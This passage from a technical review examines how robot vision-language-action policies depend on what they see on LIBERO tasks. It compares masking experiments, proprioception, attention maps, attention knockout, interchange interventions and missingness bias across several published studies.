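- LIBERO-10: complete longer tasks, most of them with two parts, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

The per-task success rates imply 50 rollouts per task for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT and 30 for OpenVLA.

The masks come from the simulator, which can label each object's pixels. Shi and colleagues masked the target objects, the gripper, the robot without its gripper, the whole robot, and the background (everything else). They edited each frame in every camera view before the policy received it, but did not change the instruction or the simulated world. A masked cup is therefore still on the table, and the robot can still pick it up. On a real robot, a separate vision model would have to find the cup in every frame, and its mistakes would be hard to tell apart from the policy's.

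The most thorough version fills the region with an estimate of the surrounding background colour. Shi and colleagues also tried black and mosaic fills, which leave more of the outline visible and usually reduced success less. The table shows the drop in success in percentage points, averaged over the four suites.

| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (success rate) | 86.6% | 69.5% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
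| Target objects | 76.45 | 47.75 | 60.25 | 21.40 |
| Gripper | 52.90 | 52.33 | 3.10 | 2.55 |
| Robot without gripper | 6.95 | 46.50 | 4.95 | 6.45 |
| Whole robot | 56.25 | 69.42 | 18.35 | 36.67 |

The table has no row for the background because Shi and colleagues did not use this fill on it in LIBERO. Painting the background black lowered the first three policies' scores by between 25 and 30 points and X-VLA's by about 4.

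The size of a drop in success rate depends on how often the policy succeeded before anything was hidden. OpenVLA succeeded once in 1,200 rollouts with the whole robot hidden, so its drop of 69.42 points is nearly its entire original success rate. Hiding the target reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more points than OpenVLA's, but OpenVLA lost a larger share of its successes (69% versus 63%). Which of the two relies more on seeing the target therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of successes. π0.5 had the largest drop by both measures, losing 88% of its successes.

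The averages also hide some unexpected successes. With the target hidden, π0.5 succeeds 13% of the time on LIBERO-Object, almost entirely because of two items, butter (52%) and chocolate pudding (70%). OpenVLA-OFT put a book in a desk caddy in all 50 attempts with the target painted over. X-VLA put hidden groceries in the basket 94% of the time. Either the objects' positions in LIBERO vary so little that these policies can reach for the usual place, or the painted patch gives the location away, but we can't tell which from success rates alone.

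### Why the policies need to see different things

Much of the difference probably comes from the inputs each policy receives. OpenVLA gets a single image and no measurement of the arm's position, so painting the robot out of the image leaves it with no information about where the gripper is. OpenVLA-OFT also gets a wrist camera image and proprioception (the robot's measurements of its joints or its gripper's position), so it can locate the gripper without seeing it. Hiding the gripper lowered its performance by only 3 points.

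π0.5 is in between. Unlike the original, the version released for LIBERO doesn't read the joint positions, but it does have a wrist camera, which shows the gripper and the object close together. That would explain why hiding the gripper cost 53 points and hiding the rest of the arm only 7.

This explanation is plausible, but the policies also differ in size, training and how they produce actions. X-VLA doesn't fit the explanation well, because Shi and colleagues list no proprioception among its inputs, yet it lost under 3 points when the gripper was hidden.

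Suh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained two copies of π0.5, one with proprioception and one without, from the same starting weights and with the same settings. They did the same with GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. Then they had the simulator leave the robot or the objects out of one camera's image, so that the image showed what was behind them instead of a painted patch. In a control condition, the same renderer left everything visible. Each success rate below is from 150 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial.

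| Hidden from one camera | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, scene camera | 50.7% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Robot, wrist camera | 49.3% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Objects, scene camera | 42.0% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the controls were between 93% and 99%. Proprioception recovered a good part of the performance lost when the robot was hidden, but none of the performance lost when the objects were hidden from the wrist camera, as expected, since joint measurements contain no information about where a bowl is. Suh and colleagues trained only one copy of each kind of policy, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training, but the pattern is the same in both families of policy.

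Two policies trained on similar tasks can come to rely on different information, because training doesn't require a policy to extract from the image what another input already supplies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with cameras. It compares OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained without the wrist camera. In ordinary tests their success rates were close, at 97.1% with the wrist camera and 95.3% without it. Moving the scene camera lowered the rates to 59.7% and 16.8%, respectively.

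Different named objects can also give a policy the same information, just as two views of the same cup can. X-VLA lost 2.55 points with the gripper hidden, 6.45 with the rest of the robot hidden, and 36.67 with both hidden, far more than the 9 points expected if the effects simply added up. Apparently either part alone provides nearly enough information for X-VLA to locate its arm. The effect is smaller in OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 18.35 points with both hidden, compared with about 8 for the sum of the separate losses. Covering an object in every camera therefore doesn't remove information that another visible object also provides.

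### Two success rates for the same policy

π0.5's unmasked success on LIBERO-10 is 75.0% in this experiment. In another experiment in the same paper, in which Shi and colleagues blocked connections inside the network, the unmodified policy scored 93.5%. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

The 18.5-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. The first figure comes from 500 rollouts and the second from 200, so random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. LIBERO-Goal has a similar gap, 80.0% against 96.0%. But OpenVLA's unmasked scores differ by no more than about 4 points on any suite, so the problem seems specific to π0.5.

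In the masking experiment, the unmasked policy opened the middle drawer in only 8% of attempts. At that rate, its LIBERO-Goal average in the other experiment could not have exceeded 90.8%, even with perfect scores on the other nine tasks. It averaged 96% there, which requires at least 60% on the drawer task, so the policy or the way it ran must have differed between the two experiments.

A third experiment in the paper, which changes the wording of the instructions, supports the lower figure. With the original wording, π0.5 averaged 81% on seven of the LIBERO-10 tasks. The masking experiment gives 77% on the same seven, while an overall score of 93.5% would require an average of at least 91% on those seven. The two experiments that edit the policy's inputs appear to have used one setup and the experiment inside the network another. The difference could be in the weights, a shorter time limit,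 or the number of actions executed before the policy gets a new observation, but the published results don't show which.

Comparisons between masks are mostly safe, because every mask has the same 75% baseline. The sizes of the falls are less certain. Hiding the target brought π0.5 down to 0% on LIBERO-10, a fall of 75 points here but 93.5 from the other setup's baseline. With the higher baselines and the same masked success rates, the average fall from hiding the target would be about 87 points instead of 76.45. The lower baseline may also mean that the policy was already less reliable before masking, which could make it easier to disrupt. On the task with the stove and the moka pot, painting out the arm but leaving the gripper visible cut its success rate from 64% to 0%, although the average for the suite fell only to 52.6%.

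### Do some policies barely use their cameras?

Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with black, and success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera and left the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Yet the paper concludes that some policies work by "a bare memorization of the trajectory instead of relying on visual feedback".

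The policies that failed on black images can't literally have been replaying a memorized movement, since that wouldn't require a camera. But their failure is only weak evidence that they rely heavily on the camera. A policy that has never received a black image might fail on one even if it normally makes little use of what the camera shows.

Frozen cameras make a better test because a frozen image is an ordinary picture that is out of date. Suh and colleagues found that frozen images did more harm than black ones. The reverse should hold if a policy ignored what was in the picture. The figures are success rates for the policies with proprioception, averaged over three LIBERO suites.

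| Fault from the start | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

These two policies clearly use the picture, and they keep following it when it is wrong. Fei and colleagues tested different policies, a few of which might behave differently, but their near-zero results in the dark don't suggest this.

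The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a policy may use vision to recognize a familiar scene and track its progress through the task, while taking the target's position largely from memory. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely hurt the performance of five of the policies, while moving the target hurt it a lot. When they changed the instruction to ask for a different object in the same scene, the policies tended to fetch the original one. X-VLA's success with invisible groceries is also consistent with this claim.

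However, moving the target doesn't test this cleanly, because a policy might see where the bowl has gone and still fail if it never learned to reach there. The weaker claim also doesn't fit every policy. Hiding the objects from the wrist camera reduced the success rates of π0.5 and GR00T to nearly zero, even though the scene camera still showed the objects in their usual places.

### What a count of successes leaves out

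Success rates alone can make two camera faults look fairly similar even when one leads to much more dangerous behavior. When Suh and colleagues disabled the wrist camera from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial with black images and 0% with frozen images. With black images, the robot displaced an object it should have left alone in 5.3% of attempts and never recorded a sustained contact force above 100 newtons. With frozen images, it displaced such an object in 42.7% of attempts and recorded a sustained force above 100 newtons in 36.0%.

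Successful attempts can also involve problems. When π0.5 controlled a real robot arm to put a block in a bowl, it succeeded in nine of ten trials with the scene camera blacked out, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it shouldn't have. Real trials also take a lot of effort, so there are usually few of them. Simulated rollouts take less effort each, but an experiment can need many of them. Shi and colleagues' experiment involved 30,000 rollouts for π0.5 alone, with 500 for each of fifteen conditions in each of four suites.

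Even that many rollouts don't show when the hidden object mattered. If the target is hidden throughout, a failure could mean that the robot set off in the wrong direction, missed the grasp or let go in the wrong place. Suh and colleagues partly separated these stages by starting the camera fault later, shortly after the gripper closed. The delay raised π0.5's success from 21.3% to 77.3% with a black wrist camera and from 0% to 69.3% with a frozen one, so the wrist view seems to matter most up to the grasp. With a frozen scene camera, success rose only from 2.7% to 6.7%, presumably because the robot still had to find the plate.

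The comparison is imperfect because a fault that starts later is also shorter, and because the trigger responds to how far the fingers have closed, so it can go off when the gripper is empty. Hiding an object for one second at a time would locate the critical moment more precisely, but each interval would need its own set of rollouts.

It is even harder to tell whether masking removed the policy's reason for acting or only the information it needed to carry out the action. The right movement depends on where the hand is, and OpenVLA can get that information only from the image. Hiding the robot can therefore make the policy fail even if it wasn't relying on a spurious cue, just as a person reaching for a cup in a dark room would miss it. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe OpenVLA's need to see the whole robot as a brittle dependence and discuss it under visual shortcuts.

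Painting the background black might likewise remove either a cue that the policy shouldn't rely on or the table edge that helps it judge distances. A general difficulty judging distances doesn't explain OpenVLA-OFT's results on LIBERO-Object very well. All ten tasks have the robot put a grocery item in a basket, yet with the background black it succeeded in 100% of attempts with the chocolate pudding and 2% with the cream cheese. Something specific to the item must matter, but the success rates don't show what it is.

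In one case, hiding more of the scene did less harm. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 3.2% of attempts with the gripper painted out and in 26.4% with the whole robot painted out. The second mask hides the arm as well as the gripper, so loss of information alone can't explain the difference. An image of an arm with no gripper may be less like the images the policy was trained on than an image with no arm.

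## What attention and internal interventions show

Hiding a cup shows whether a policy needs to see it, but not what the policy uses it for. The policy might need the cup to decide what to pick up, to work out where to reach, or both, and the rollout fails in each case. To separate these uses, researchers read the values that the policy's network computes internally or change them while it runs.

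### The appeal of attention maps

π0.5 and OpenVLA are both transformers. A transformer cuts each image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the instruction, as a list of numbers. In every layer, each position collects information from the others:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}.$$

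The network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the lists. The length of a query is $d$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $j$'s value that goes into position $i$'s new information. The weights for each position $i$ are positive and add up to 1. An attention map overlays these weights on the image.

A single ordinary inference produces all the attention weights, whereas an ISS map needs a hundred or more masked runs. The camera image is not altered, so the policy's reaction to blur is not a concern. The weights are available for every layer and position, so a researcher can examine separately which image patches the word "cup" attends to and which the action attends to.

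Attention maps take little enough compute to calculate throughout a rollout, as Shi and colleagues did on LIBERO-10. In the task with the stove and the moka pot, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot between the first and second halves of the rollout.

Gradients are another internal signal that takes little compute to obtain. *MAEA* (2023), an early attempt to use them on robot policies, estimated how much simulated household agents relied on the image, the instruction and their own previous action. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and a policy that barely reacts to a slightly dimmer cup may still fail when the cup disappears.

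### Why a large weight can mean a small influence

The main problem is that the attention weight is only one of two factors in the formula. Suppose an action position attends to two patches, a wall with weight 0.9 and a cup with weight 0.1. If the part of the value that matters for the movement is 0.1 for the wall and 5 for the cup, the wall contributes 0.09 and the cup 0.5. The cup then contributes more than five times as much as the wall with one ninth of the weight. Later layers may also not use either contribution.

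Attention weights must add up to 1, so some patches get a large share even when none of them is useful. After the first layer, the list of numbers for each patch also contains information from other patches. The list for a patch of wall may hold information about the cup, so heavy attention to that patch in a late layer could be the network retrieving the cup's position.

Zhang and colleagues point out that attention shows where a model focuses but doesn't establish that the action depends on those regions. They also consider the token norm, which is the length of the vector representing a patch. It takes even less computation but has the same weakness, since a long vector may have no effect on the action.

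### Does attention fall on the wall or on the robot?

Two of the papers, both of which tested π0.5, seem to disagree about where VLAs attend. Zhang and colleagues say that attention falls mostly on regions irrelevant to the task, such as the background, while Shi and colleagues find that it falls mostly on the robot and the objects.

Shi and colleagues used the simulator's labels to mark the patches that show the robot or the task's objects, and then computed three numbers for each map. Mass is the share of all attention that falls on the marked patches. The overlap score takes the tenth of patches with the most attention and divides the number that are also marked by the number that are in either group. The hit rate is how often the single most-attended patch is a marked one. These are the results for full rollouts on LIBERO-10:

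| | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on robot and objects | 63% | 59% |
| Overlap with robot and objects | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Overlap with objects alone | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Hit rate on robot and objects | 63% | 96% |

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the robot and objects cover. If they covered 63% of it, perfectly even attention would also give a mass of 63%. The overlap score gives a rough limit. When the marked region is larger than a tenth of the image, the highest possible overlap is 0.1 divided by the region's share, so a score of 0.22 means a share of at most about 45%. π0.5's attention therefore does seem to favour the robot and objects. For OpenVLA the limit is about 51%, so its mass of 59% is less convincing, but its hit rate is very high. (The limit is only rough because it treats an average over frames as if it came from one frame.)

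For π0.5, the mass is 61% in the first half of the rollouts and 58% in the second, but 63% overall. An overall average can't be higher than the averages for both halves, so the 63% figure probably uses a different set of marked patches, perhaps one that includes the objects from both parts of the task.

There is less evidence for the opposing view. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim and illustrate it with maps from one task, closing a jar, in which attention and token norm both spread widely over the background. The only figure they give there is that 76% of the region scored highest by token norm in the front camera's view was nuisance.

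The two groups also looked at different kinds of attention. Zhang and colleagues describe attention inside π0.5's vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction. Shi and colleagues measured attention from the action positions to the image patches, averaged over the action positions. Both findings can be true, because wall patches could get a lot of attention while the network is encoding the scene and very little when it is computing a movement.

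Training may also explain some of the difference. The two groups fine-tuned π0.5 on different tasks, and in Shi and colleagues' example maps, action attention moves from the background towards the robot and objects during fine-tuning.

Of the two, attention from the action positions is more relevant to what drives the movement, but it shows only one route from the image to the action.

### Cutting the connections

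Shi and colleagues test whether an attention route matters by blocking it, a method they call attention knockout. Just before the network turns its raw attention scores into attention weights, they set the scores for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity. The attention weights for those pairs become zero, and the remaining ones grow so that they still add up to 1. The network's parameters, the camera images and the instruction stay the same.

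Connections were blocked at two stages, when the network processes the images and text and when it generates the action from the result. The table gives success rates averaged over four LIBERO suites, with 200 rollouts per suite.

| Blocked connection | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Action to image | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Action to all text | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text, before action generation | 40.0% | 0.0% |

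π0.5 almost always fails when its action positions can't read the image patches. OpenVLA still succeeds in 23.4% of attempts, and in 44% on LIBERO-Spatial, where it has to find a bowl. An attention map from action to image would be blank in this condition, yet OpenVLA clearly still uses the camera, because it never succeeds if the text can't read the image beforehand. In OpenVLA the text comes after the image and can absorb information from it, which the action positions then read from the text. A region with no attention from the action can therefore still influence the movement.

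As a control, Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's action positions from reading only the instruction tokens, which lowered performance by just 1.3 points. They conclude that the collapse from blocking the image is specific to the route from image to action, not a general effect of intervening. The control is rather mild, since an instruction has a handful of tokens and the two camera views have hundreds of patches. Blocking an equally large set of background patches would be a better comparison, and it would also provide some evidence about image regions, which this experiment doesn't.

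Blocking the marker that opens the text and the line break that ends it caused a drop of 8.5 points, considerably more than blocking the instruction itself, even though these two tokens have no content of their own. The network may use them to store what it has computed from the image and the instruction, or it may simply use them to absorb spare attention.

When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and instruction from exchanging information, its success rate on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to 0%. When they also stopped the action positions from reading the text, the success rate rose to 71.5%. Missing information alone can't explain the drop to 0%, because the model had even less information in the second condition. Reading the text probably hurt performance because text that has never been combined with the image is unlike anything the action part was trained on.

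The double block that left 71.5% success gives the instruction no direct route to the action, so π0.5 must have been inferring most of its tasks from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, the same block left 10.5% success, about what a policy would get by performing one of the ten tasks regardless of the instruction.

Shi and colleagues describe knockout as a test of necessity under a particular intervention. They warn against equating the failures it causes with those caused by a new environment. This seems right, because a 1.0% success rate after knockout shows that π0.5 needs its direct route from image to action, but not whether that route carries information about the cup, the table edge or a shadow.

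### Hiding a camera by its pixels or by its attention

Researchers can also block attention to an image instead of masking it. In *FlexWAM*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for whole camera views. Their policy is a world action model, a network that learns to predict future video as well as actions. It receives three camera views, and a component called the router sets the weight of each view at each moment.

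To train the router, Xu and colleagues needed an estimate of how much each camera contributes. They removed one camera at a time and measured how much the error in predicting the demonstrated action rose, with the random noise held fixed. They tried two ways of removing a camera:

- Pixel masking removes the picture from the camera's frames and runs the whole network again.
- Attention masking leaves the picture in place and stops the action positions from reading that camera's patches.

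They trained a policy with each method and tested both policies on real robots.

| | Pixel masking | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks on a conveyor | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Inserting an L-shaped peg | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Time for one evaluation of all cameras | about 494 ms | about 225 ms |

Attention masking is about 2.2 times as fast because the network processes the images once and repeats only the action part. The success rates don't show which method is better, since the peg results differ by only two successes, 17 against 19 out of 20 trials each. They also measure how well the scores train a router, not whether the scores are right about the cameras.

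Attention masking and pixel masking measure different things. In this network, the camera views exchange information before they reach the action part. If the wrist camera sees the hole, some of that information may already be in the side camera's patches, and masking attention to the wrist camera leaves it there. Masking the wrist camera's pixels removes the information everywhere, but it can also give the action part features that did not occur in training.

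Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their scores measure what a camera's branch of the network contributes, given everything that remains. These scores suit a router, which can only turn branches up or down. Masking the pixels is a better test of whether the policy depends on what the wrist camera saw.

### Moving activations from one scene to another

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the policy on one scene, the donor, and saves the activations (the numbers the network computes) at chosen positions in a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the policy on a second scene, the recipient, and overwrites the activations at the same positions with the saved ones. If the robot's planned movement changes, those activations carried information that affects the movement.

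*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this to π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In a typical recipient scene, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers used three kinds of donor:

- In donor A, the fruits have changed places and the instruction asks for the banana. The donor robot therefore also reaches left.
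- In donor B, the scene is the same and the instruction asks for the banana.
- In donor C, the fruits have changed places and the instruction still asks for the apple.

Where the recipient robot reaches depends on what the transplanted activations carry. "Left" means that the transplant changes nothing.

| The activations carry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each object is | right | left | right |
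| Which object to fetch | right | right | left |
| Where to reach | left | right | right |

Each row has a different pattern, so the three donors together can distinguish the three possibilities. The researchers compared two shifts in the gripper's planned path. One, $u$, is the shift that the transplant causes. The other, $w$, is the shift that occurs when the instruction in the original scene asks for the other object instead. Their score is

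$$E = \frac{u \cdot w}{w \cdot w}.$$

A value of 0 means no movement towards the other object's place, and 1 means that the path shifts all the way.

In the early layers, image patches encoded each object's location. $E$ was close to 1 for the most influential camera, which in π0.5 was the wrist camera. This fits Suh and colleagues' finding that π0.5 almost always failed when the objects were missing from that camera's view. The early activations at the noun ("apple" or "banana") encoded which object to fetch.

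In later layers, the text activations carried information about where to reach. Donor C shows this most clearly, because its instruction is identical to the recipient's, yet transferring its text activations redirected the robot. In layer 18 of MolmoAct2, transferring the activations at just four text positions (the noun, the full stop after the task, and two instances of "the") produced 89% of the effect of transferring them all.

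The reverse happens in π0.5, where image patches can attend to the instruction. Donor B has the same images as the recipient, but copying its image activations from π0.5's middle layers into the recipient still redirected the robot, so those activations must have contained information from the instruction. This directly supports the earlier concern about attention maps, because a patch that is bright in a middle layer's attention map may hold information that came from somewhere else.

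The study also traced what reaches the action part of the network. In all three models, most of the influence passed through a band of one to three neighbouring layers. Transplanting this input at three layers gave an $E$ of about 0.7 in MolmoBot and π0.5 and somewhat over 0.4 in MolmoAct2. With donor A, the effect never exceeded 0.022. So at the start of an attempt, the earlier layers seem to combine the object's name with the layout of the scene and pass the action part a place to reach for.

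The researchers then trained a version of MolmoBot whose action part reads only three of the 36 layers. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. With the same amount of further training, the success rate was 17.8% when the action part read only layer 12, which is outside the band, and 44.5% when it read only layer 24. This supports the finding, but a layer after the band would have been a fairer control than layer 12. A policy that reads only layer 12 uses just the first third or so of the vision-language network, so it might do badly wherever the band was.

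Interchange interventions come closest to answering the question that hiding objects left open, because they separate choosing an object from locating it. The donor activations also come from a real scene, so the network does produce them, although it may not produce the mixture of donor and recipient activations.

The evidence covers only the first moment of an attempt, 13 pairs of objects and two positions, so it doesn't show what the network relies on during a grasp. The researchers also moved all of a camera's patches at once, so the results don't show which part of the picture mattered. To test whether a shadow mattered, they could move just the patches that contain it, but they would need two scenes that differ only in the shadow, so they would already have to suspect it. Random masks can reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

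## Whether masking reveals a cause or an unnatural image

Random masks can reveal an unsuspected cue, but they create images unlike any in the policy's training data, such as a kitchen with a black rectangle or a half-blurred cup. If the action changes, the policy may have needed what was under the mask, or it may have reacted to the mask itself.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment with hidden objects, π0.5 succeeded in 3.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Object when they painted over the gripper in an estimate of the background colour. It succeeded in 97.4% when they painted the gripper black, slightly more than the 95.6% with nothing hidden. Both masks cover the gripper, so the 94-point difference must come from the replacement, meaning what goes into the masked region.

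### A flatworm or a crossword puzzle

Researchers found this problem earlier in image classifiers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and recorded how a convolutional network, ResNet-50, classified what was left. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. With half of each image blacked out, its predictions across the dataset were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

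The bias also makes attribution unreliable. LIME, like RISE, scores image regions by hiding and showing them. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would.

They found two remedies. One is to train the network on images with half the patches missing. De Haan and colleagues trained their policies in a similar way, so the objection barely applies to their search. But retraining doesn't help to explain an existing VLA, because it produces a different policy. The other is to use a vision transformer, which takes a list of patches and can run on a shorter list. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested mostly gave the same prediction even when they dropped large parts of the image. VLAs are transformers too, but ISS and the masks used by Shi and colleagues edit the pixels and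 keep the list at full length, so they don't get this benefit.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found this bias in a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches pushed its answers towards "healthy" while the tumour was still in view. They compared several remedies on medical images, text and tables. Replacing the hidden parts with more neutral values gave inconsistent results. A small linear correction to the network's output scores, fitted so that the corrected answers on masked inputs matched the original answers on intact ones, often did better than retraining or changing the architecture. Its success suggests that much of the bias shifts the outputs in the same direction, whatever the mask hides. In a robot policy, the equivalent might be a drift towards some average movement,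 but the study didn't test robots.

A general effect of this kind has little effect on an ISS ranking. If blurring any cell adds 0.1 to the squared change in action, all the scores rise equally and their order stays the same. The ranking can be distorted, however, if the effect depends on location. If blur next to the gripper disturbs the policy more than blur in a corner, the cells next to the gripper get high scores even if the policy didn't need what they showed. When a single object is hidden throughout a rollout, even a general effect doesn't cancel out, so the test needs a control, such as the same shape in the same paint over an empty part of the table.

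### An intervention on the network

The standard reply to the objection is that editing an input is a real intervention, even if the resulting image looks unnatural. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by distinguishing the features of an object in the world, $\tilde X$, from the numbers an algorithm receives, $X$. The two are normally equal, but masking changes part of $X$ and leaves $\tilde X$ unchanged. Because the algorithm computes its output from $X$, the inputs are causes of the output, and we can conclude this without knowing the causal relations in the physical scene.

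Masking is a causal test, but only of how the network responds to its input. Janzing and colleagues say they mean the causality of a "technical input / output system", not relations between things outside the computer. A policy might ignore the colour of walls but stop whenever a large black rectangle appears. Masking the wall in black would then change the policy's action, and the black pixels would be the cause. A researcher who concluded that the robot would fail in a kitchen with green walls would still be wrong, because blacking out the wall doesn't test the effect of repainting it.

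The measured effect therefore depends on both the region masked and what replaces it. Janzing and colleagues recommend keeping the visible inputs as they are and averaging over many values for the hidden ones, rather than using a single fill. These values are drawn from their usual distribution, regardless of what is visible. For a camera image, that could mean pasting in the same rectangle from randomly chosen training frames.

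Their reason for ignoring the visible part comes from a small example, which works equally well with the cup and the bowl. Let $x_1$ be the cup's position and $x_2$ the bowl's, each either 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. The policy is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the bowl. Now hide the cup and fill in its position with the best guess from the bowl. The guess is always right, so the output follows the bowl. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs, then gives the bowl

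$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \pm\tfrac{1}{4},$$

although the policy doesn't use it. If the fill ignores the bowl, the bowl's score is exactly zero.

An image generator fills a masked region with content that suits its surroundings, so the more natural its output looks, the more likely it is to restore information that the mask was supposed to remove. Pasting in patches from random frames avoids this but leaves visible seams and perhaps part of an object, such as half a cup. In general, a fill can't both look natural in its surroundings and be independent of them, so no replacement is right for every purpose.

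### What each replacement removes

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | The patch's own content | Traces of it in neighbouring patches | A patch that may match no real image |
| Blur | Edges and fine detail | Colour, brightness and large shapes | An out-of-focus area |
| Black | Texture and colour | The outline | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Mosaic | Fine detail | Rough colour, position and size | A grid of blocks |
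| Background colour | Appearance and much of the outline | Shadows, and a faint edge where the colour is off | A flat patch |
| Generated inpainting | The object and its outline | Shadows, reflections and glare outside the mask | Invented background |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mean embedding, the average token in their formal definition of ISS, keeps the input within a valid range and produces fewer artefacts than zeroing does. That is doubtful, because an average can be unlike everything it averages. The average of many photographs, for example, is a brownish haze. The image encoder also mixes information between patches before any are masked, so the patches around a masked cup may still contain information about it. Their procedure computes the maps with blur instead, so this argument doesn't apply to the maps.

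Blurring barely changes a white wall or a soft shadow, but it changes a small cup with sharp edges a lot. ISS will therefore tend to understate reliance on wall colour and lighting, which are among the spurious cues that Zhang and colleagues most want to detect. A low score for a plain wall shows only that the policy doesn't depend on the wall's fine texture.

### Three replacements on the same policies

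Shi and colleagues compared masking with background colour, black and mosaic on π0.5, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Values are in the order background colour / black / mosaic. Each average comes from at least 1,200 rollouts, so differences of more than about four points are unlikely to be due to chance.

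| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target objects | 76.45 / 45.85 / 29.15 | 47.75 / 16.33 / 13.92 | 60.25 / 47.30 / 18.45 |
| Gripper | 52.90 / 6.70 / 12.45 | 52.33 / 8.67 / 34.50 | 3.10 / 1.60 / −0.40 |
| Robot without gripper | 6.95 / 4.85 / 2.50 | 46.50 / 47.83 / 39.58 | 4.95 / 4.35 / 1.80 |
| Whole robot | 56.25 / 14.45 / 18.60 | 69.42 / 66.00 / 66.92 | 18.35 / 8.75 / 4.15 |
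| Background | – / 25.25 / 7.75 | – / 30.00 / 2.83 | – / 27.05 / 4.85 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons where Shi and colleagues used both colours, masking with background colour did more harm than masking with black. This suggests that the policies didn't fail mainly because the pixels looked strange, since a solid black shape stands out more than a patch that matches its surroundings. Black probably did less harm because a black gripper still shows where the gripper is. π0.5 seems to need the gripper's position and shape but not its surface.

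Masking with the background colour can also make an image unnatural, because of what the image then shows. On LIBERO-Object, masking only the gripper in this colour harmed π0.5 more than masking the whole robot. With black masks, masking only the gripper did less harm, as expected, with 97.4% success compared with 93.6% for the whole robot, so the reversed order is specific to the background colour.

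Suh and colleagues' results also suggest that painted masks can understate how much a policy relies on an object. They removed the robot about as naturally as possible, by rendering the scene without it. On LIBERO-Spatial, their π0.5 without proprioception succeeded in at most 13.3% of attempts when the robot was missing from one camera. Shi and colleagues' π0.5, which doesn't read joint positions either, succeeded in 47.6% when the robot was painted over with background colour in every view, and in 95.0% when it was painted black. The two groups tested different copies of the policy, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Still, success was lowest with the most natural image, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unnatural images caused the failures.

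OpenVLA fits this account less well. On LIBERO-Object, it succeeded in 3.67% of attempts with a mosaic gripper and 72.0% with a black one, even though a mosaic should leave more information about the gripper than solid black does. The mosaic's blocks may hide the gripper's outline by blending it into the table, or OpenVLA may be reacting to the pattern, and the success rates don't show which explanation is right.

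Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's performance by 66 to 69 points with each of the three replacements, but the largest possible drop was 69.5 points, so the results couldn't have differed much. Missing information about the hand's position explains the failure with background colour well, but it explains the failure with black less well because black leaves the robot's silhouette visible. The silhouette does hide how far the arm reaches towards the camera, and that may be enough to make OpenVLA fail. Alternatively, OpenVLA may be unable to handle a robot that looks wrong. Agreement among the replacements rules out an artefact of just one of them, but not an artefact they all share, since a robot in any of these fills looks unlike the robot in the training images.

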